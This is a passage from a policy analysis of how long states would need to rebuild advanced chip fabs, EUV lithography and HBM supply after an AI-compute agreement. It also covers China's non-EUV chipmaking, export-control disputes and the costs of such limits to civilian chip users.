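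VerWey's averages are probably too short for an advanced fab. They include older types of chip and leave out the time spent getting permits. They also measure only the time to the start of production, when output may still be low. Because the study counts only fabs that were producing by December 2020, it misses slow projects that began late in the decade. On the other hand, it excludes expansions of existing sites, which are often quicker because the land, power and water are already there.

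A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). On the same call, TSMC scheduled volume production for the first half of 2027 at a 3 nm fab it is adding to its existing cluster in Tainan, Taiwan. Because that is only about a year later, TSMC must have started on the building well before the call or already had suitable space. Its second fab in Japan, which will also make 3 nm chips, is not due until 2028.

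### Steps that run in parallel

The Arizona fabs and TSMC's statements give a range for most of the steps in a rebuild:

| Step | Time | Place and date |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 11 months from announcement to construction | First Arizona fab, United States, 2020–2021 |
| Steel frame | At least 14 months | Second Arizona fab, United States, 2022–2024 |
| Whole building | Two to three years | Second Arizona fab, United States, 2022–2025 |
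| EUV machine order | 12 to 18 months | ASML, Netherlands, orders in the mid-2020s |
| From the first tools to volume production | 7 to 14 months, as planned | Second Arizona fab, United States, 2026–2027 |
| Raising yield and output | One to two years | Wei's estimate for new fabs, Taiwan, 2026 |
| Processing a wafer | Three to six months | Typical range, with ASML's figure as the upper limit |
| Packaging and shipping | About ten weeks | Epoch AI's model, for accelerators in 2024–2025 |

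Several of these overlap. A company can order tools while builders pour the concrete, and train staff at the same time. Each step can start once the steps it depends on are complete:

finish of a step = latest finish among the steps it depends on + its own duration

The rebuild therefore takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose a state spends 6 months on permits and 24 on the building. It orders EUV machines on the first day, and they arrive after 18 months. Installing and qualifying the tools takes 9 months, and raising the yield takes 12. Meanwhile the state trains staff for 18 months and builds a packaging plant in 24. These steps add up to 111 months, but the fab would reach full output after 51, because the longest chain is permits, building, installation and yield.

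If ASML delivered the machines in 12 months instead of 18, the state would save no time, because the machines would have to wait for the building. If delivery took 48 months, the machines would become the bottleneck and the total would rise to 69 months. So the delays from different limits on chipmaking don't simply add up. Destroying a fab as well as its EUV machines, for example, adds little delay if the machines take longer to replace than the fab.

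Packaging and memory can also take the longest to rebuild. TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar, more than a year after its first fab there began volume production. A state that rebuilt its logic fabs but had no source of HBM or advanced packaging could not turn its finished wafers into accelerators.

### Four starting points

The time to the first sizeable shipments of accelerators depends mainly on what has survived. These rough estimates assume that the state has a proven process, a finished chip design, and working memory and packaging plants:

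| Starting point | Longest chain | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Idle fab with its tools | Restart, wafers, packaging | 6 to 10 months after a short stop, 8 to 17 after several years |
| Fab without EUV machines | New machines, installation, wafers, packaging | Two to three years, or 11 to 20 months with stored machines |
| No fab, but working toolmakers | Permits, building, installation, yield | Three to six years |
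| No fab and no EUV toolmaker | Factories for EUV parts, first machines, installation, yield | Five to ten years with the old staff and designs, probably 10 to 15 or more without |

**Idle fab with its tools.** A state would need five to eight months to process and package its first wafers, however quickly the tools restarted. After a short stop, restarting them might take one or two months. VerWey reports that a power failure in Texas in February 2021 shut the chip plants of Samsung, NXP and Infineon for several weeks. Those plants had full staff, fresh materials and regular suppliers, so a fab that had been sealed for years would take longer to restart. The higher range allows three to nine months to restart and requalify such a fab.

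**Fab without EUV machines.** The state would wait 12 to 18 months for new machines, spend 6 to 12 months installing and qualifying them, and then need the same 5 to 8 months for wafers and packaging. The rest of the fab could restart during the wait. If the state got its old machines back from storage, it would not have to order new ones. Both timelines depend on ASML's cooperation. Demand for ASML's machines is already high, so a state without priority could wait much longer, and one that had just broken an agreement might get none.

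**With no fab but working toolmakers**, rebuilding would take three to five years, based on Wei's figures of two to three years for building and one to two for ramping up. Permits could take up to another year. Tools could normally be ordered and delivered during construction. The first accelerators could ship before the fab reached full output. The first Arizona fab's timeline falls within this range, whether measured from the announcement or from the start of construction.

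A state without an experienced chipmaker would take longer. An analyst in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) said that Elon Musk's Terafab, a planned chip complex in Texas, would need five to ten years to materialise. In July 2026, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14 (TSMC's next generation after 2 nm), build the capacity and ramp it up. A state returning to a known process could skip the development work, but a newcomer would have to repeat much of it.

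Old chip designs also save time. Customers take two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, and another one or two to qualify it and bring it to volume production, as Wei explained in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*. A state could restart with an accelerator from before the agreement if it still had the design files and the same process. If it had to use a different process, it might finish its fab before it had a chip design ready to produce.

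**No fab and no EUV toolmaker.** This estimate assumes governments have closed the companies that make EUV machines, but other toolmakers are still working. Re-equipping the factories for mirrors, lasers and light sources might take two to four years. Building and debugging the first machines might take one to three more. Installing them and raising the yield would probably take another two or three, since Intel needed more than two and a half years to get from its first High-NA machine to volume production. The state could build its fab during the first two steps, so construction wouldn't add to the total.

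### Would the toolmakers take more than a decade to replace?

The If Anyone Builds It website, which draws on MIRI's technical governance team, estimates that replicating the supply chain for advanced chips would probably take over a decade, even for technologically advanced countries. The site presents its ideas, including this estimate, as first drafts and not as authoritative. The estimate seems to be for a country copying an industry it has never had, which is harder than rebuilding it would be for the countries that built it originally.

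The history of EUV lithography seems to support a long estimate. Japanese researchers were experimenting with the idea in the mid-1980s, and ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume production only around 2019, more than 30 years after the first experiments and about 13 years after the first prototypes.

But much of that time went into finding out what would work. For years nobody knew whether any light source could become bright enough, and companies spent a lot of money on a rival design they later abandoned. Engineers who rebuilt the machines would already know that tin droplets and two laser pulses produce enough light, and that mirrors of the required quality are possible. They could also give up some performance. Two of today's machines can print the processors for a million accelerators a year, so 20 machines running at a tenth of the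 speed could do the same.

The parts of an EUV machine are hard to make, even for a builder who knows that the machine works. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to the US Congress, says that if an EUV mirror were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be less than two centimetres high. A factory that had lost its polishing and measuring tools would have to make those before it could make the mirrors. The testimony also cites the ASML chief executive's view that China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines. China has money, many engineers and the knowledge that EUV works, but it lacks ASML's designs and suppliers, so its position is similar to that of a state rebuilding without those designs and suppliers.

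The time needed to rebuild also depends on how much is destroyed. According to McGuire, 80 to 85 percent of the market for chipmaking tools belongs to five companies: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. They hold the entire market for the most advanced etching, deposition and measuring tools, among others. If an agreement closed all five, a rebuilding state would have several hard problems to solve. It could work on them in parallel, but it would have to split the same engineers among them, and a delay in any one could hold up the whole fab.

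MIRI's estimate of over a decade therefore looks reasonable for a state working alone without the original designs, or for a world that had dismantled all its toolmakers. It is probably too long for the Netherlands, Germany and the United States working together a few years after closing only the EUV factories. They would still have most of the people, the files and a large network of working suppliers, though this advantage would shrink the longer the agreement lasted.

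### What makes a rebuild faster or slower

Surviving staff matter most, because people learn much of how to run a fab on the job and never fully write it down. A small change in one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and experienced engineers recognise patterns that a manual leaves out. TSMC passes on this knowledge in person. According to MacRumors, the first engineers hired for its Arizona fab arrived in Taiwan for training in April 2021, the month construction began. TSMC also launches its newest processes in Taiwan because the fabs have to work closely with its research teams.

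When experienced staff are available, a process can move to a new site with little loss. Early yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab were higher than at its plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune. This is good evidence that a company can rebuild a known process without years of discovery if it still runs that process elsewhere. After a worldwide shutdown, there would be no working fab to send trainees to.

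Skills also fade. *Chips for America* (Yung and Harrison, 2025) quotes Andy Grove, a former chief executive of Intel, as saying that the United States "broke the chain of experience" when it moved manufacturing abroad. The American share of world chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 8 percent in 2024. Keeping many of the best chip designers and toolmakers did not preserve the country's ability to run leading fabs at scale.

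The longer an agreement lasts, the fewer specialists would remain to rebuild fabs and their tools. At an invented loss rate of 8 percent a year from retirement, death or fading skills, about 43 percent would remain after ten years and 19 percent after twenty. A state could slow the loss by keeping teams together on older chips or by paying people to teach. Deliberately breaking up the teams, as some proposals recommend, would speed up the loss. The loss could also be uneven, since a single specialist process can depend on a handful of people.

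Drawings and spare parts help most when there are people who can use them. ASML's experience with its old PAS 5500 machines suggests that even a company still in business can lose track of how its own parts work. Some supplies can't be stored until a restart. VerWey notes that many of the chemicals fabs use have a limited shelf life. If their makers had closed or switched to other products, a fab with all its tools working would still have to wait for new chemicals.

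Governments can use emergency powers to shorten some steps. In the United States, permits under the Clean Air Act have been the main obstacle to approving fabs quickly, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. Waiving them could save several months. A government could also send construction workers to the site and take tools from other fabs. But building an American fab as fast as the average Taiwanese one of the 2010s would shorten construction by only about nine months.

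Converting an existing fab could save much more time than speeding up construction of a new one. TSMC is already converting some of its 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips, and plans to use space from two older fabs to support its leading-edge business. A state could switch a working phone-chip fab to AI accelerators without constructing anything.

More money can speed up fab construction only so much. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between 60 and 64 billion dollars, and its customers want far more chips than it can make, yet its new fabs still take years. "It is not money to help you to compete," Wei said, according to Tom's Hardware. He has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, because it discourages customers from backing rivals, but TSMC's own timelines support his claim.

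### Could AI speed it up?

Even if advanced AI did the engineering, it might shorten these timelines less than some people expect, because most of the time arguably goes on physical processes that better planning cannot hurry. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. Each wafer spends months in the fab going through hundreds of interacting steps. Engineers cannot simulate these steps well enough to predict which dies will fail, so they have to make real wafers and examine them. Some defects appear only when the fab runs thousands of wafers.

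The effect can be written as:

time with AI = physical time + (thinking time ÷ speed-up)

Suppose that raising the yield takes six rounds of experiments, each with two months of processing wafers and one month of analysing the results and planning the next round, for a total of 18 months. AI that did the analysis and planning ten times faster would cut the total to 12.6 months, and AI that did them instantly would cut it to 12. AI would save less time in construction. If planning took two months of a 24-month project, doing it ten times faster would save less than two months.

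The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that AI would need as many experiments as people do. If better analysis reduced the six rounds to four, the total would fall to 8.4 months, less than half the original time. Fabs can also process wafers with different settings side by side, and AI might choose those settings better than people do. The time AI saves therefore depends more on how much it can learn from each wafer than on how fast it thinks.

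By late 2026, AI agents can complete long software and research tasks with little supervision, so much of the engineering that the argument assigns to future AI is within reach today. Chipmaking schedules don't yet show a large effect. TSMC has a strong incentive to use AI to expand faster, but in April 2026 Wei still said a new fab takes two to three years, and in July he said there were "no shortcuts" to a new process. Y.J. Mii, the company's co-chief operating officer, made a similar point in September (Chen 2026, *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*).

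This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies planned the fabs that open in 2027 years earlier, before AI was this capable, so any large gain from AI would appear only in later schedules. TSMC is also cautious and would lose a lot from a failed experiment. A state racing to rebuild would accept more risk, and probably yields too low for any commercial customer to pay for.

AI would probably save the most time if the toolmakers had disappeared, because that rebuild would involve far more design, programming and fault-finding than building a familiar fab. If half of an eight-year effort were this kind of work, speeding that work up tenfold would reduce the total to about four and a half years. AI could write control software, search old records and suggest substitutes for parts that nobody makes any more. It would help much less with knowledge that nobody recorded, and public models are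 unlikely to have learned TSMC's and Zeiss's most valuable methods, which are trade secrets.

The terms of the agreement would also affect how much AI could help with rebuilding. If the agreement let data centres keep running existing models, a departing state would have at least the AI that existed when development stopped. If governments had destroyed most AI chips, the state might have too few left to run large teams of AI agents, and human engineers would have to do more of the work.

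## Could China make advanced chips without ASML's EUV machines?

China already makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV, mostly on immersion DUV machines that it bought from ASML. It makes far fewer advanced chips than Taiwan, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many can go into AI accelerators. But China has no EUV machines, so an agreement that restricted only those would constrain Taiwan, South Korea and the United States without limiting China's current production. Rebuild times would be comparable across these countries only if China also accepted limits on its immersion machines, its memory plants and its programme to build its own lithography machines.

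### How SMIC prints 7 nm chips

A single immersion exposure can print lines only down to about 80 nm apart. SMIC, China's largest foundry, needs them much closer together, so it relies on multiple patterning, including quadruple patterning for the tightest layers. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that SMIC's main customer, Huawei, has filed patents on quadruple patterning. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled ASML machines, not to Chinese ones.

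SMIC's newest process in mass production is N+3. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor made on it and found that the closest metal lines are 32.5 nm apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. The chip has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than chips made on TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses some EUV, but only half the density of the 3 nm process that Nvidia is moving to. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology that still falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

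Quadruple patterning can in principle print lines about 20 nm apart, so SMIC has not reached the limit of its machines. The obstacles are cost and yield. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, says that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, a fab has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical steps. The report estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC. It also cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. SMIC does not publish its yields, so these figures are uncertain.

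Low yields hurt AI accelerators more than phone chips because accelerator dies are larger. If defects land on the wafer at random, then:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a phone die of 137 square millimetres has an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres would yield only 12 percent. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the two processor dies in its Ascend accelerators from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. At that defect rate, the yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent, and each wafer would supply about 25 accelerators instead of 7.

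SMIC has enough lithography machines to make a million of the newer Ascends a year. An ASML immersion machine can perform up to 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, and each wafer needs about 100. That many Ascends would therefore occupy two machines at full speed, or five at a third of that speed, which is roughly what EUV machines seem to achieve in practice. China has about 350 immersion machines, although most of them print other kinds of chips. Chinese companies bought about 90 from ASML in 2024 alone, by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate.

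Output is growing from a low base. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers of this class, presumably per month, and wants to reach 100,000 within one to two years. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that a second foundry, Hua Hong, has also started 7 nm production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

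### Memory is scarcer than processors

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should make 5.9 million accelerators, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The main constraint is HBM. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for Huawei's accelerators comes from, and the last column here divides the total by the speed of each chip:

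| Memory | Accelerators in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory of the type used in phones, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative, but the stockpile is better documented. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, shortly before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. After that, Chinese-made memory alone could support accelerators equal to about 500,000 H100s a year at the 2026 rate.

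SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that accelerators with Chinese HBM would provide only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output would equal 12 to 18 million H100s, at least half of Nvidia's current output.

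### What a limit on EUV machines alone would do

If governments took every EUV machine out of service, TSMC, Samsung and Intel would lose their leading processes, but SMIC could continue production as before because it doesn't use EUV machines. The American side could still make AI chips, because TSMC could return to the 7 nm process it began using in 2018, which relied only on immersion machines and produced Nvidia's 2020 accelerator, the A100. TSMC would probably get better yields than SMIC, but it would first have to convert production lines and revive old designs.

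Which side would rebuild faster depends on how much computing power it needs. Suppose both sides start with no usable accelerators. China's fabs have kept running on other chips, so its first accelerators take five to eight months, and its output then equals 500,000 H100s a year. The American side waits two to three years for new EUV machines and then makes accelerators at Nvidia's 2026 rate. Leaving aside TSMC's 7 nm option, the formula for rebuild time gives:

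| Computing power needed, in H100s | China | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 to 10 months | 2 to 3 years |
| 1 million | about 2.5 years | 2 to 3 years |
| 10 million | more than 20 years | 2.5 to 3.5 years |

China would be well ahead in a small programme and far behind in a large one. The American figures are somewhat optimistic for large programmes, since ASML would deliver the machines gradually. The table also assumes China's output stays the same, which is unlikely. At 12 million H100s a year, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China could get the equivalent of 10 million in about a year and a half. Better algorithms would also help China. So an agreement limited to EUV machines would favour China more with every year it lasted.

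### Chinese lithography machines

China is also trying to replace ASML's immersion machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding the companies involved and helping to get their machines into fabs. SMIC is testing a machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. It reportedly uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

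In July 2026 an anonymous source said that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was leading mass production of immersion machines, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* gives targets of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. These targets are low for mass production, given that ASML can build 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

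Forecasts for these machines differ partly because they are for different milestones. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* predicts that Chinese machines will first make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale between 2032 and 2038. Yuliangsheng designed its current machine for 28 nm chips, so both forecasts could be right.

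The EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. The best account, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies on people with knowledge of the project. In early 2025 a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters published. The team built it partly with components from old ASML machines and restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Its main weakness is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

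The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). There still seems to be no evidence that the prototype has made a chip.

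Commercial production would come later. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade. The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate a date in two ways:

- ASML's early demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 were roughly comparable to the Chinese prototype. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV 12 to 14 years later. Adding those years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.
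- Western companies took 23 years to get from their first EUV consortium in 1997 to that same milestone. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as the start, which gives 2038 to 2044.

Both estimates are based on ASML's experience alone, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches failed, it can hire people who built the original machines, and its engineers can use AI. But its suppliers are weaker. Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresists used in older DUV lithography, and they have barely begun work on resists for EUV.

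For an agreement, 2030 is probably a more useful date than 2040. The later forecasts are for commercially competitive machines, but a state that had left the agreement could accept slow machines and poor yields.

Other Chinese light sources are further from use. The startup Langdao Silex has shown a 15-watt source and needs another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce several hundred watts. A group linked to Tsinghua University is working on a particle accelerator that would produce EUV light, and has reportedly received funding for a test site. Neither group has a complete lithography machine.

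Huawei also hopes to reduce its need for finer printing by bonding one layer of circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to use it in accelerators from 2030, and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 with two 5 nm-class dies. Yield is again the difficulty. If 12 percent of large dies work and Huawei cannot test them before bonding, only about 1 percent of two-die stacks will work. China can still import most of the bonding tools, so an agreement to limit chip performance would have to cover them as well as lithography.

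### Could an agreement limit memory instead?

An HBM limit would affect both sides, unlike an EUV limit. Inspectors would need to watch only a few companies: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron on one side, and CXMT and the smaller XMC on the other.

Negotiators would first have to agree on how to share the reductions, and each government would dislike the formula the other preferred. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. If both sides accepted the same ceiling in gigabytes, the United States and its partners would have to give up nearly all of their production, while China would give up very little. If both cut production by the same percentage, China would stay far behind while the agreement lasted.

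A second problem is that Huawei can make accelerators without HBM. Those that use phone-type memory provide about 43 percent of its computing power this year, and an HBM cap would not affect them. Their memory transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 for the version with HBM, so they are slow at tasks that constantly reread a large model. Huawei designed them mainly for processing prompts. An agreement could cover both kinds by limiting the memory bandwidth of finished accelerators, but inspectors could not enforce that limit at the memory plant, because the same memory goes into phones.

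HBM limits would also add little rebuild time on their own. The memory dies in an HBM stack come from the same kind of production line as ordinary memory. A company that had stopped making HBM could start again within months if it still had its stacking equipment. For a longer delay, governments would have to remove that equipment and find existing stacks. China's purchases in late 2024 suggest that companies would hoard HBM as soon as negotiations became public.

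### Who controls the immersion machines?

A bill before the US Congress shows that restricting China's immersion machines may be hard, even though it doesn't require China's consent. The MATCH Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in April 2026, would stop companies from selling immersion machines to China or servicing those already there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, explains that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

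Supporters say the current rules have an obvious gap. The rules bar only certain Chinese companies from buying less advanced immersion machines, which can still make 7 nm chips. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), written before the bill, reports that 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. It also argues that ASML's machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that withdrawing it would significantly degrade China's fleet within a year. China would then have to choose whether to use its few experienced lithography engineers to keep old machines running or to develop new ones.

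The Dutch government objects mainly to the reach of the US MATCH Act. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that apply beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could stop ASML from doing any business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that a crucial vote in Congress was approaching at the time. Up to 9 billion dollars of ASML's sales are also at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

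ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. CNAS replies that China has been trying to become self-sufficient for more than a decade and would continue anyway. The EUV prototype supports CNAS's argument, since China built it while it could still buy immersion machines. But there is some evidence for Dassen's view. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's, and that toolmakers need working fabs to find and fix faults. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, all named in the bill, are due to receive the first domestic immersion machines. A ban would probably give Chinese toolmakers more committed customers, while leaving those customers with worse machines for several years.

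CNAS's claim about maintenance is less certain than it sounds, because the six-month interval comes from one expert and China could strip some of its 350 machines for parts to keep others running. About five machines are enough to make a million accelerators a year, so AI chip production might be the last to fall.

No single government fully controls the machines. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, but the United States has leverage because ASML's light sources come from California. The American Enterprise Institute suggests that, as a last resort if diplomacy fails, the United States extend its export rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. It expects this would cause deep friction with the Dutch and probable retaliation from China.

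A future agreement might need the same leverage. As long as Chinese fabs depend on ASML's engineers, the Netherlands could withdraw them if China broke its commitments. If the MATCH Act forces them out first, China will have to learn to manage without them, and the threat will be much weaker by the time anyone negotiates an agreement.

### What each side would have to give up

For rebuild times to be comparable, both sides would have to give up whatever lets them restart quickly. That means different things for each:

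| | United States and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Store the machines or their key parts abroad | Hand over the prototype and open the programme to inspectors |
| Immersion DUV | Close 7 nm production lines | Close the 7 nm lines at SMIC and Hua Hong, and store some machines abroad |
| Toolmakers | Stop ASML from building EUV machines | Stop or cap production of immersion machines and end EUV development |
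| Memory | Remove HBM stacking equipment at SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Do the same at CXMT and XMC, and declare stockpiles |

Immersion machines are the hardest equipment to restrict. If China closed its 7 nm lines but kept the machines running on older chips, it could switch a few of them back within months. Removing the etching and deposition tools used for multiple patterning would help less in China than elsewhere, because China has strong companies in those fields. According to James, Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA there. Lithography machines would be much harder for China to replace, but it needs immersion machines to make many ordinary chips and could not give up all 350 without severely damaging the rest of its industry. Inspectors would have to monitor those that remained, along with the immersion machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

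China would also worry about what would happen after a breakdown. If both sides lost all their advanced machines, the Americans could turn to ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf for new ones. China would depend on its own industry, which leading Chinese chip executives call "small, fragmented and weak", according to TrendForce. China would therefore have good reason to demand that the Western EUV factories close too, or that it share control of them.

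Verification would be harder for the United States than for China. ASML's factories and customers are well known, but China keeps its EUV programme secret. Reuters reports that some recruits work under false names and that Huawei keeps its teams isolated from one another. Inspectors could confirm that the Shenzhen prototype was gone, but they would struggle to rule out a second one.

Delay would make the bargain harder to reach. China has only a few domestic immersion machines to give up today, and nearly all its advanced production still relies on equipment that ASML made and can count. If Chinese companies meet their target of 20 machines in 2027 and keep expanding, each year will add machines that no foreign supplier has a record of.

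## What would the limits cost civilian chip users?

How much civilians would lose depends mainly on whether a limit applies only to AI accelerators or also to the production lines they share with other chips. A ban on accelerators alone would probably make phones and laptops cheaper, although people would gradually lose AI services as existing chips wore out. Ending all EUV production would remove the processes that earn TSMC more than two-thirds of its wafer revenue, and would worsen the current memory shortage. But the limits that spare civilians do the least to slow a rebuild, because a fab that makes phone processors can switch to AI processors within months.

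### Who uses leading-edge chips

Leading-edge fabs also make the main processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, as well as chips that direct network traffic and some processors for cars. Apple's A19 phone processor and M5 laptop processor come from TSMC's 3 nm lines, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*. Intel's first 2 nm device was a laptop processor, and Samsung's was a phone processor. Memory makers also use EUV to produce much of the newest DRAM, the working memory in nearly every phone and computer.

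TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 gives a rough picture of demand. The shares come from 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*:

| Use | Share of TSMC's revenue | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 68% | AI accelerators, processors for servers and personal computers, network chips |
| Smartphones | 21% | Phone processors |
| Cars | 4% | Driver assistance, displays and controls |
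| Internet of things | 4% | Small connected devices |
| Everything else | 3% | Other electronics |

The first category covers much more than AI accelerators. It brought in 58 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to VectorShift, while accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage, according to TSMC's January 2026 call on SemiWiki. Accelerators therefore made up about a third of the category's revenue that year, though their share has probably risen since.

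Revenue shares can also make civilian demand look weaker than it is. Phones fell from 30 percent of TSMC's revenue to 21 percent in a year, but total revenue grew from 33.1 billion to 46.7 billion dollars, so phone revenue stayed just under 10 billion. TSMC raised its prices that year, so it probably made somewhat fewer phone wafers, but the drop was much smaller than a third.

Advanced wafers are also far more expensive than older ones. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) records 3.96 million wafers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with 63 percent of wafer revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm. Epoch AI estimates that world production at those nodes was about 1.09 million wafers that quarter, so they made up at most 27 percent of TSMC's shipments. TSMC must therefore have earned, on average, at least four and a half times as much per wafer at those nodes as at its others. The figures by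 use are further distorted because they include packaging, which AI customers buy in large amounts.

Independent estimates show AI's share of wafers rising quickly. SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* put AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60 percent in 2026 and project 86 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 10 percent was for all advanced logic in 2025, and it counted only the four leading American designers.

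AI's current share of wafers at 5 nm and below falls between those figures, by a rough calculation. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC could reach 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm early in the fourth quarter and nearly 100,000 at 2 nm by the end of the year. If 5 nm output is still near its late-2025 level of 213,000, AI's 3 nm wafers alone make up about a fifth of the total. Accelerators made on the 5 nm lines, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, might bring AI's share to around 30 percent, which would still leave most of the wafers for other products.

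### What the memory shortage shows

In 2025 and 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory scarce and ordinary devices more expensive. HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same kind of production line, and Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers that produced more HBM therefore had less capacity for other memory. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers.

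The shortage soon affected products that contain no AI accelerator. Beebom's *TSMC Hiking 3nm Chip Prices Due to AI Demand* describes significant increases in phone prices. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's July earnings call that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. TSMC repeated the warning in October, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*.

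A shortage of one component can also worsen a shortage of another. When memory is expensive, phone sales fall and phone makers buy fewer wafers. TSMC can then use some of the freed wafers for AI accelerators, which increases demand for HBM. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis calls the phone industry the "release valve" for this reason.

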